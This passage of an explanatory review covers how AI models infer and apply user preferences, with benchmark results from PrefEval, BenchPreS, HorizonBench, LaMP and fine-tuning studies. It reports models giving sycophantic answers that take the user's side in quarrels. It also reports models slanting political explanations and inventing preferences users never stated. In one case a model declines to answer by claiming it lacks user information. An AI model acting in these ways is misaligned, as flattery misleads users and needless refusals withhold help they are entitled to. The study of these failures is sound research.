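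By Bayes' rule, seeing a user choose a short sentence multiplies the odds that she likes short sentences by about 1.03 under the first rule and about 19 under the second. Dumoulin and colleagues find the first rule unrealistic for text of varying length, but think experiments should determine which rule to use. Developers could get evidence by watching people choose for someone whose tastes are known, or pursue a goal set by the experimenter. They would still have to assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

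### Confusion, habit and temptation

Behaviour that looks like a preference may come from a misunderstanding. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Fishbane and colleagues on people summoned to court in New York City for low-level offences, 47% of whom failed to appear. When the researchers put the time and place near the top of the summons form, failures to appear fell by seven percentage points. At least some of the absences had therefore been due to confusion, rather than the deliberate choice that the threat of an arrest warrant is meant to deter. Similarly, a user who never opens the detailed version of an assistant's answer may not know that it exists.

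Designers face an "inversion problem" when they have data on behaviour but want to know about a mental state (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, *The Inversion Problem*, 2023). The paper's example is an imaginary pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner finishes any bag of Doritos within reach and used to limit the habit by buying only small bags, but the pantry orders large ones. More data would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner eats, but would not show how much the owner wants to eat.

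Agan and colleagues audited Facebook and found that, in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after allowing for how interested the user was in the content. When asked, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. People may not answer such questions honestly, but two other findings support the view that quick, automatic clicks caused the bias. The feature that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase bias in a laboratory version of the task.

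For temptation, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, made the ambiguity exact. In their model, a person looking through posts or videos has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides the rest of the time. Suppose the reflective self wants n items on average, and impulse then carries the user through m more. Let v be the value of an item the user wants, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Then

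average session length = n + m

average net value = n(v − W) − mW

If v = 2 and W = 1, a user gains 1 from each item they want and loses 1 on each item they don't. A user who wants ten items and views all ten gains 10. A user who wants six but views four more gains 6 − 4 = 2. Both sessions last ten items on average, so their length doesn't show which user is better off.

If a platform makes its content more tempting but no more valuable, sessions grow longer while users gain less from them, until users abruptly stop visiting. In that case, the content that produces the longest sessions has no net value to the user. But more tempting content can also be more valuable, and then session length and value rise together up to a point. A long conversation with an assistant is similarly ambiguous, since the user might be absorbed, stuck on a problem or putting off work.

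Some actions take more deliberation than others, which can help a system infer what users prefer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing clicks with slower actions, such as reading to the end or commenting. If the two differ widely for some content, clicks are a poor guide to what users want from it. Designers could also survey a few users about what they want after thinking it over, and learn how the answers relate to behaviour. The survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that 18-year-old athletes don't mind. This corrects the system's estimate for an individual only to the extent that the person resembles the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan said in 2023 that methods for making the correction person by person were entirely lacking.

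### Preferences that change

The calculation for the emails treated being vegetarian as permanent. Suppose 20% of vegetarians give it up each year and 2% of other people take it up. After a year with no new evidence, a 0.64 probability that the user is vegetarian should fall to 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.02, or 0.52. We can estimate typical rates of change from dated records of many people, but we need new evidence from this user to tell whether she has changed.

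Preferences that depend on the situation, like the chemistry teacher's wish for short answers when she has guests, create a different problem. The old preference comes back, so the system needs evidence from each situation. Twenty choices spread evenly over four situations leave only five for each. A developer can learn more from these choices by assuming that the user has a general preference that shifts modestly with the situation, but this will mislead the system about anyone whose preferences differ sharply between situations.

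A person can also have conflicting preferences about the same thing, depending on when they choose. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, someone would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 next Saturday. Economists explain such choices by assuming that people apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate. If that discount cuts values to 45%, $10 tomorrow is worth $4.50, less than $5 today. From a week away, Sunday's $10 is worth $4.50, more than the $2.25 that Saturday's $5 is worth. A system that assumed this discount could therefore predict both choices.

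An assistant can't tell from the rule which choice to help with. Psychologists similarly distinguish "hot" states, such as anger, from "cool" ones. Suppose a furious user asks for a harsher version of an email to her manager. Records of whether she later regrets such emails would show whether her preference lasts, but someone still has to decide that her cooler judgement should count for more. The best person to decide this in advance is the user, as the pantry's owner did by choosing to buy small bags.

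### Preferences formed by the question

A user may also have had no preference until someone asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* collects research suggesting that people often construct preferences on the spot, using whatever cues are available. The main evidence is that equivalent ways of asking produce different answers. In the standard example, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the second bet. In an article also called *The construction of preference*, Slovic points out that these reversals violate a basic principle of rational choice theories, that the method of asking shouldn't affect the order of a person's preferences.

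Irrelevant details can have the same effect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, though the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their values.

A system could learn one preference from a user's ratings and another from the same user's choices. A Bayesian model can account for this by making the likelihood of a response depend on the question as well as the preference, but this helps only if the user had a preference before being asked. Someone who has never thought about whether recipes should give weights or volumes may come to prefer whichever the assistant offers first, in which case the assistant has helped create the preference it is trying to infer.

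Asking in more than one way helps to check whether a user already had a preference. If she prefers short answers when she rates them, when she compares them and again a week later, she probably preferred them before anyone asked. Inconsistent answers, like many of those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, are harder to interpret, because people may have had no settled preference or may have been careless. Changing the wording helps to separate these explanations. If the change shifts answers in a consistent direction, that suggests people form the preference as they answer, since carelessness alone should scatter the answers. When the wording decides the answer, an assistant would do better to leave the choice open than to store a preference.

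### What users approve of and what they would endorse

A user may like an answer now and, after thinking about it, wish the assistant had given a different one. Ludwig and colleagues write the gap as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

where X stands for the person's circumstances and tastes, D is the choice the person makes, and D* is the choice they would make after careful thought, with all the information they could feasibly have had at the time. If D is how much someone saves for retirement, ε is negative when they save too little by their own considered standard.

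Different methods make different assumptions about the error ε. Taking every choice at face value means assuming that ε is zero. Nudging everyone towards saving more means assuming that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. More than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 in one survey wished they had saved more, but someone facing eviction may need to save less. Recommender systems rely on errors averaging out among similar people and choices, and ordinary reward models do much the same. If a user reliably gives a thumbs up to flattery that she would reject on reflection, her errors do not average out, and more feedback makes the model more confident, wrongly, that she prefers flattery.

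Ludwig and colleagues propose a test that gives a small random sample of users further information and suggestions, then checks whether they change their choices. People who have already reached their considered judgement should change less often. The test needs care because a suggestion can persuade people without informing them. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. The test would be fairer if users heard the best case for each option and were asked again some days later.

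### Sycophancy when a model knows the user

Approval and endorsement are likely to differ when a user asks for advice about a quarrel. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take the user's side more often when they have information about the user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

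Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student drawn from that history). The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Memory profile | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
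| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. That is accurate enough to make the largest increases in sycophancy credible, but not the smallest. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that access to a user's history doesn't always increase sycophancy, and the models differ too much for us to predict how newer ones would behave.

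The increases don't show that the models had inferred who wanted reassurance. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had more effect than the profiles. For the two models Jain and colleagues checked, how accurately the model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference.

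Accurate inference did matter for politics. The students rated how closely policy explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding the students' history made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched a student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point, when the model could describe those views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all. So a model can give a user a more one-sided account by acting on a preference it inferred correctly. Whether that is a fault depends on what the student wanted from the explanation, and the study measured only the match with their views, not whether they would endorse the slant on reflection.

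Finding that out would mean showing users both versions, telling them what had changed, and asking later which they were glad to have read. Jain and colleagues suggest an easier check that doesn't need the user's judgement, in which the system compares its answer with one written without the user's context. If adding a profile that contains nothing about the quarrel changes the verdict from "partly your fault" to "not your fault", the developer has good reason to distrust the second answer, even if the user likes it.

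## Instructions, persona prompts and stored preferences

The easiest way to personalise an assistant is to put text about the user before the user's message. A language model computes each next word from all the text before it, so the added text changes the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the model goes back to its usual answer when the text is removed. One model can therefore serve millions of people with different tastes.

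If m is the added text, x the request, and a and b two possible answers, then

π(b | m, x) / π(a | m, x) = k · π(b | x) / π(a | x)

where k is the factor by which the text multiplies the odds of b over a. How large k needs to be depends on the model's default. In the wine-stain example, strong optimisation on pooled judgements left the policy writing the short answer nearly 4,800 times as often as the explanation. If a remark from the user multiplied the odds of the explanation by 100, the user would still get it only about 2% of the time. A factor of 50,000 would raise that to 91%. These factors are invented, but they show why a hint can fail where an order succeeds. Developers train models to follow instructions, so "always explain the chemistry" usually has a very large effect, while a passing remark three weeks earlier may have almost none.

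### What the products add to the prompt

Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and the software adds to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users on the two cheapest plans get 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, and other users get 5,000. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists account-wide instructions, separate instructions for each project, and a choice of styles. ChatGPT also offers preset personalities, such as Friendly, but OpenAI intends these to affect only how the assistant talks to the user, not the emails or code it writes on request.

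A persona description states who the user is, such as "a 68-year-old retired nurse in Ohio", rather than what the user wants. Saved memories are notes the assistant keeps from one conversation to use in later ones. Retrieved excerpts are passages that a search finds in old conversations when the user makes a new request. Adding search results to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation.

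ChatGPT's first memory system, from 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says these notes tended to become outdated. Since 2025, a background process called dreaming has also drawn memories from past chats, and a 2026 version keeps a broader summary up to date. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system may also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, and looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the answer.

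Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user chats. On paid plans it can also search past conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google says Gemini similarly determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps would help with a request. In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was extending the use of past chats to free users outside Europe. In these products, software selects which stored facts are relevant to the present request.

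### One request, four ways to fail

Suppose a user who dislikes jazz asks for a three-day itinerary in New Orleans, a city famous for it. She may never have told the assistant that she dislikes it. Few people would think to include this in 250 words about themselves, and it may not have been relevant to anything she asked before.

Or she may have mentioned it in March, when she asked for help with a birthday playlist, and the system fails to retrieve it. The system may never have saved the remark, or it may have searched for text resembling "three days in New Orleans" and found her old questions about flights.

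Even if "dislikes jazz" reaches the prompt, the model still has to connect it with an itinerary request that doesn't mention music. A model that misses the connection will write the itinerary it would write for anyone, including an evening at a jazz club.

The model may also connect the preference to the request and still give its default answer. Its reply begins "Since you're not a jazz fan" and then recommends Preservation Hall, a jazz venue, for her second night.

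The user gets much the same itinerary in every case, but the remedies differ. Better search can't find a preference she never stated, and asking her again wastes time if the model already has the answer but doesn't use it.

### Filling the gap with a persona

When a user has stated no preference, a model can guess one from a description of the user. Suppose half the users are retired and half are students, and 60% of the retired users and 40% of the students prefer long answers to short ones. A model that picks the more common preference in each group gives every retired user a long answer and every student a short one. It is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it gave everyone the same length.

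But the model now treats the two groups as opposites, when their preferences differ by only 20 percentage points, and it ignores the 40% of each group who disagree with the majority. A description points to the most common preference in a group, and a model trained to favour high-scoring answers will tend to give that one every time. This is why persona prompts tend to produce narrower and more stereotyped preferences than people hold. If the model varied its guesses to match the real proportions, it would reproduce the variety but be right only 52% of the time, because it still wouldn't know which retired users were the exceptions.

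There is some evidence of this narrowing. The users that Zollo and colleagues simulated from written descriptions agreed with one another far more often than their other simulated users did. Zhang and colleagues found that real people's values vary much more within countries than between them, so a persona that gives a user's nationality says little about that user's values. Neither study compared a model's persona-based choices with those of the people described, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

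By default, Claude's memory doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, race, religion or politics, which are often the basis for stereotypes. This also excludes useful facts that the user has stated. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude can remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, but only if the user has turned on memory for sensitive topics.

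### PrefEval

The jazz example comes from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called PrefEval. It contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, across 20 everyday topics such as travel and shopping. The researchers chose questions for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference.

Each preference appears in three forms, giving 3,000 pairs in total. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In one implicit form, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In the other, the user reveals the preference in a single sentence of a longer conversation about something else. Up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations separate the preference from the question.

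The study tested ten models, mostly by having them write answers. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer was helpful and respected the preference, and a manual check of 200 judgements found that 5% were wrong. When preferences were stated explicitly and the models had no further help, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five exchanges and was close to zero after 300.

The table shows how three of the strongest models in the study performed on questions about restaurants. The reminder was a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

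| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder didn't state the user's preference, yet it raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91% after ten exchanges. Gemini must therefore have been able to find the preference and follow it, but without the reminder it usually didn't connect the preference with the question. After 300 exchanges, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they couldn't find the preference, even though it was still in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview could still find it after 300 exchanges but rarely used it without a reminder.

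Retrieval worked best for most models. The system searched the conversation for the five exchanges most similar to the question and added them to the prompt. The one-sentence reminder generally came next, ahead of more elaborate methods such as having the model criticise and revise its own answer. (Fine-tuning on PrefEval also helped.)

Reminders made models less likely to overlook the preference but also introduced new errors. In some answers, models acknowledged the preference and then violated it, and in others they invented one the user had never expressed. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Implicit preferences were harder to follow than explicit ones, though which implicit form was harder varied by model.

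Models followed a preference more often when the conversation also contained other preferences, even an earlier one that contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the additional preferences made the models pay more attention to all the stated preferences.

Models did much better when choosing among four answers than when writing their own. At about 3,000 tokens, without a reminder, six models chose correctly 42–74% of the time, while accuracy on written answers was below 10% for most models at that length. Choosing is easier partly because the options show the model what the choice depends on. Models may also be able to guess, since three options violate the preference and the fourth can stand out.

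### Results on newer models

PrefEval tested models available by early 2025. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were much better than the others at using preferences in written answers, but their scores still fell as conversations grew longer and preferences became less explicit. Moving the unrelated conversation to after the preference and just before the question lowered scores further, even though the total length stayed the same.

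With 142,000 tokens of history, a reminder helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did, so they could evidently still find the preferences but didn't always use them unprompted. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped more.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the multiple-choice format inflates scores. When they showed models one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores were usually lower and closer to chance. PrefEval's multiple-choice results may therefore overstate how well models knew the preference.

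Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often ChatGPT followed a user's preferences, which rose from 55.3% with the 2025 memory system to 71.3% with the 2026 one. The new system still failed more than a quarter of the time. OpenAI designed the test, so the figures aren't comparable with PrefEval's.

### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

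In every PrefEval question, the correct response follows the preference. A model that applied every stored preference to every request that seemed relevant would do well on such a test, but its users might still be unhappy with it. For example, someone who likes jokes and emojis in ordinary chats probably doesn't want them in a loan application.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for users with long stored profiles. Each profile included five preferences about matters such as tone, emojis and nicknames. Human annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only clear cases. The table shows how often four of the models applied each kind of preference. The last column gives the results with a prompt to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task.

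| Model | Suitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

One message to a bank's loan officer began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so retrieval wasn't the problem. Turning on explicit reasoning didn't help, because it made models apply more preferences of both kinds.

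Yoon and colleagues stress that the extra instruction did not eliminate the errors. But it cut Gemini's error rate by 74 points and lowered its use of suitable preferences by only four. Gemini could evidently distinguish most of the unsuitable preferences from the suitable ones, but without the instruction it still used the unsuitable ones.

Everyday situations seem harder. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user insists on hand-poured single-origin coffee and wants advice on what to buy at a market stall. She can afford it in the first situation, but in the second her wristband has only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn.

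Claude Opus 5 picked the right one of four replies in both situations. When it wrote its own answers, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee later from another shop.

This was typical of the models, which used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the pairs that counted and wrote suitable answers to both in only 4–18%. The 71–92% range hardly changed when Lu and colleagues looked only at pairs where the same model had chosen the right reply both times. As in PrefEval, models that could recognise a suitable answer often failed to write one.

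These percentages may make the problem look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as by suggesting one drink if the user is alone and another if she has company, though many users would find that helpful. Another language model judged the answers and counted even implicit reliance on the preference as use. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied, but they checked a revised set, not the one used to test the models.

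A stricter prompt also helped less here than in *BenchPreS*. It lowered Claude Opus 5's share of wrong choices in the second kind of situation from 11.5% to 3.6%, but written answers changed less. The prompt may have helped less here because a model has to work out what the credit on a wristband means for a coffee order, whereas it can easily recognise a letter to a tax official as formal.

PrefEval put each preference early in a long conversation, while both newer tests supplied preferences in a block of stored memories, which models may treat more like orders. The results therefore don't simply show that older models ignored preferences and newer ones overuse them. Developers know that models can overuse preferences. OpenAI says it uses information from custom instructions to teach its models to adapt to them "without overdoing it".

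### When the stored preference is out of date

A stored preference may be out of date by the time the system uses it. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, some of whose preferences changed after a life event. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The test is to pick which of five answers suits her now, when one of the five fits her old preference.

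The best of 25 models was right on 52.8% of all questions, including those about preferences that hadn't changed. When a preference had changed, every model wrongly chose the old one more often than it would have if its errors were evenly spread. Replacing the full history with retrieved passages lowered accuracy, because the conversation about the life event never names the new preference. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

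Models may have no reasonable way to infer the answers to some of these questions. Only some of the histories include later evidence of the new preference, and a new chief executive might equally want more Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which helps explain why ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

The study of real people suggests that keeping the old preference is usually sensible. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large shift in at least two of the ratings, and some of those shifts may have been ordinary inconsistency. A system that dropped old preferences after every life event would therefore make more mistakes than it corrected.

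OpenAI's dreaming process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, because the original note contains a date. It is harder to tell when a note that someone enjoys Socratic discussion has become outdated, since it has no such date.

### Why prompts are still a good place to start

Prompts often work well for simple preferences that the user has stated. With only a reminder, o1-preview followed 98% of restaurant preferences across 300 unrelated exchanges, and the four models in the *BenchPreS* table applied nearly nine in ten suitable preferences. In the title-writing test by Rezk and colleagues, including eight examples of a researcher's choices in the prompt helped the larger models more than a personalised reward model did. Prompts also need no training for each user, so an assistant can start acting on a preference in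 its next reply.

Users can also read and correct stored preferences. Anthropic lists everything in Claude's memory by topic, and if a user corrects a company's old name in one place, all later conversations use the new one. Nobody can find a mistake by looking at the vector that a reward model uses to represent a user's tastes.

ChatGPT's newer memory is harder to inspect than the older list of saved memories. OpenAI says the newer memory's summary may leave out details the system can still use, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that mentions it. Some users can switch back to the older list, but it misses more of what they say in passing.

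"I'm vegetarian" works well in a prompt because the user knows it, can state it in two words and wants it applied to nearly every recipe. A chemistry teacher who likes explanations except when her guests are at the table would need a longer instruction, and she may never have noticed this pattern in what she likes.

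## Fine-tuning a model for one user

A prompt can contain only what the user or the software has put into words. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can also teach it patterns in those examples that nobody has described. If the chemistry teacher's favourite answers include short ones from dinner parties and long ones from lesson planning, a fine-tuned model could in principle learn when she wants each.

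### What the update changes

Developers can fine-tune on texts the user wrote or on choices the user made. For a text, the usual penalty is

−Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the word at position t and y_<t stands for the words before it. Each training step raises the probability of the words in the text. The push on a word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. If the user's email opens with "Hiya" and the model gave that word a 1% chance, the push is 0.99. For a word the model expected with 90% probability, it is only 0.10. Training therefore concentrates on whatever makes the text unusual, which helps with learning a style. But a client's name and a spelling mistake are also unusual, and the model learns those too.

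For choices, developers can use DPO. Neither penalty has a term for the reason the user liked an example.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a user has made ten choices, and each time she picked a short, informal answer over a long, formal one. Let a be the value she puts on brevity and b the value she puts on informality. In every comparison, the chosen answer leads by a + b, so the penalty depends only on the sum. If training stops when the sum is 3, the model predicts each of the ten choices with 95% confidence. Three very different users fit equally well:

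| What the user cares about | a | b | Chance of choosing short and formal over long and informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity only | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Informality only | 0 | 3 | 5% |

The user's data doesn't distinguish between these rows, so the result depends on the model's existing habits. If a and b start at zero and the model detects both qualities equally well, each training step raises them by the same amount, which gives the middle row. If the model's internal signal for informality is twice as strong, informality gets four times the credit, because its weight grows twice as fast and then multiplies a signal twice as large. The sum of 3 then splits into 0.6 for brevity and 2.4 for informality. The model gives the short, formal answer only a 14% chance, so a user who just wanted fewer words would usually get long, chatty answers.

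A thousand more choices between short, informal answers and long, formal ones would not show whether the user cares about brevity or informality. But if she picked a short, formal answer over a long, informal one just once, the odds that she cares only about brevity rather than only about informality would rise from even to 20 to 1. Such pairs may be rare in her history, though, if the model's informal answers also tend to be short.

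Real answers differ in many more than two ways. Ten examples might also share a subject, a list format or a cheerful opening, and fine-tuning can reproduce any of these.

### Adapters and what they cost

Training all of a model's weights for each user would mean storing a complete copy of the model per person. For Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta with almost 7 billion weights, each copy would take up about 13.5 gigabytes. Developers usually keep the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead.

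The most common design, low-rank adaptation, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. Many of the tables in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have only 65,536 weights. Adapting two tables in each of the model's 32 layers takes about 4.2 million weights per user, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A million users would need 8.4 terabytes, which a company can easily store.

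The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Each user needs a separate training run, and the server has to load the right adapter when that user writes. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on, so a company that replaces its model has to retrain every adapter. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) describes several attempts to make adapters practical for many users, including building them from shared parts, grouping users and updating adapters continually.

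Changing preferences cause more trouble for an adapter than for a written memory. Suppose a user chose the short answer in 100 comparisons and then, after changing jobs, the long answer in ten. An adapter fitted to all 110 choices would still favour short answers, with 91% confidence. Dropping the old choices would leave only ten to learn from. With a written memory, the user could replace "prefers short answers" with "prefers long answers". Deleting an old conversation also leaves its influence in the adapter until someone retrains it.

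Adapters also need more data than most users have. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed OPPU, a method that gives each user a separate adapter. It trained the shared model on other users' data, then tested OPPU on the 100 users with the longest histories. Few users of an assistant have histories that long.

### LaMP

OPPU's tests used LaMP, a benchmark in which a system gets some of a person's past documents and predicts something else that person wrote or chose. In three of its seven tasks, the system picks from fixed options, such as which tag someone gave a film or how many stars went with a product review. In the other four, it writes a short text, such as a news headline or the subject line of an email.

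Retrieval helps on the LaMP benchmark. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the search component to find documents that improve the model's output. Its best method beat a model with no personal data by 15.3% on average, though the gain ranged from 1.0% to 33.8% across tasks.

Whether an adapter does better than retrieval depends heavily on which users and search method a study tests. OPPU's tests used the same model, Llama-2-7B, for both methods, but two choices favoured adapters. The users had unusually long histories, and the retrieval system used BM25, a standard keyword search with no training for the task. The trained search methods in the other study improved on the best earlier results by 5.5% on average. So even if adapters did clearly better in OPPU's tests, that wouldn't show that they beat the best retrieval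 or that they help someone with a short history.

*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* points out that retrieval slows the answer down and that a prompt can hold only so much text. An adapter doesn't lengthen the prompt and can learn from a history too long to fit in one. The same paper criticises existing per-user methods for not clearly separating the personal signal from a neutral reference. For example, some words in a headline reflect the journalist's style and others would appear in any headline about the same event, and an adapter may learn both.

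LaMP measures how well a system can reproduce a person's past behaviour. The usual score for its writing tasks is word overlap. If a journalist's real headline was "How to remove wine from cotton", the suggestion "Getting wine out of a shirt" shares one word in six with it. "How to remove ink from cotton" shares five in six but is about a different stain. The journalist would presumably prefer the first, but the score doesn't take her opinion into account. LaMP also can't test whether people want an assistant to write as they do. A doctor may write terse notes and still want a full explanation when she asks about her pension.

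### PrefEval's fine-tuning experiment

Fine-tuning can also teach a shared model to follow whatever preferences a user has expressed. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. They generated the training answers by prompting Mistral itself with a reminder to respect the user's preference, then left the reminder out of the training prompts, so the model learned to answer as though it had been reminded.

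Fine-tuning worked well for explicit preferences. On unseen topics, the fine-tuned model alone did better than the original model with retrieval, which had been the best method. A model trained with ten unrelated exchanges between the preference and the question handled gaps of up to 70 exchanges much better than models trained with fewer. In a sample of 100 test questions, the fine-tuned model gave more weight than the original model to the words that stated the preference as it wrote its answers.

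Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on PrefEval's two implicit forms, a passing remark and a choice from a list, with five unrelated exchanges before the question. In one example of a remark, a school librarian planning a trip to a bookshop says she likes places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks because she has a severe intolerance. In one example of a choice, the assistant offers a salad bar with many gluten-free options, a sandwich shop, an Italian restaurant and a pub. The user picks the salad bar and says the others don't work for her.

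The table shows how often the model's answers respected the preference. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the original model had a reminder and ten unrelated exchanges.

| Topic and form | Original model | After fine-tuning | Original model with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, passing remark | 1.79% | 55.36% | 54.72% |
| Restaurants, choice from a list | 3.57% | 14.29% | 49.06% |
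| Hotels, passing remark | 14.81% | 74.07% | 82.69% |
| Hotels, choice from a list | 11.11% | 51.85% | 80.77% |

The percentages in the fine-tuning columns correspond to small samples of 56 restaurant questions and 54 hotel questions. A score of 14.29% means eight correct answers out of 56, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Still, the gap between 31 correct answers for passing remarks and eight for choices is too large to be due to chance.

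The passing remark does state the preference, so the model only has to notice it and remember it. A choice from a list usually requires an inference, and it has the same weakness as the ten short, informal answers. A salad bar is also lighter than a pub meal, easier for vegetarians and perhaps cheaper. Zhao and colleagues wrote the lists so that only one option fitted the intended preference, but they acknowledge that a choice doesn't identify the preference with certainty. (Some of the users help by giving a reason, such as wanting to avoid peanuts.)

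Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the original model could often work out what a choice implied. With a reminder, it respected nearly half the restaurant preferences and four-fifths of the hotel preferences that users had revealed through choices, even after a longer gap. Fine-tuning taught the model to use these preferences without a reminder much less reliably than it taught it to use passing remarks.

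The training data probably explain this. Every preference in them was stated plainly, so a model could fit the examples equally well by learning to look for such statements or by learning to work out what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on explicit preferences strengthened the model's ability to infer preferences. The hotel results give that conclusion some support, but most of the improvement on passing remarks could come from better attention to what users say.

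### Teaching one model to adapt from a few choices

An adapter has to learn about a user from that user's examples alone, once the shared model is fixed. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, instead trained one model to learn about new users from a few choices in its prompt. The name stands for few-shot preference optimisation, where "few-shot" means learning from a handful of examples. Training repeats these steps:

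1. Pick a user from the training set and put a few of that user's choices into the prompt.
2. Add another question, with two answers that the same user has compared.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that it favours the answer this user chose.

For the last step, Singh and colleagues mainly used a penalty called IPO:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Here h measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, using the same log-probability ratios as DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed value of h, which is 5 when β is 0.1, so IPO doesn't push the model to become ever more certain about a few choices.

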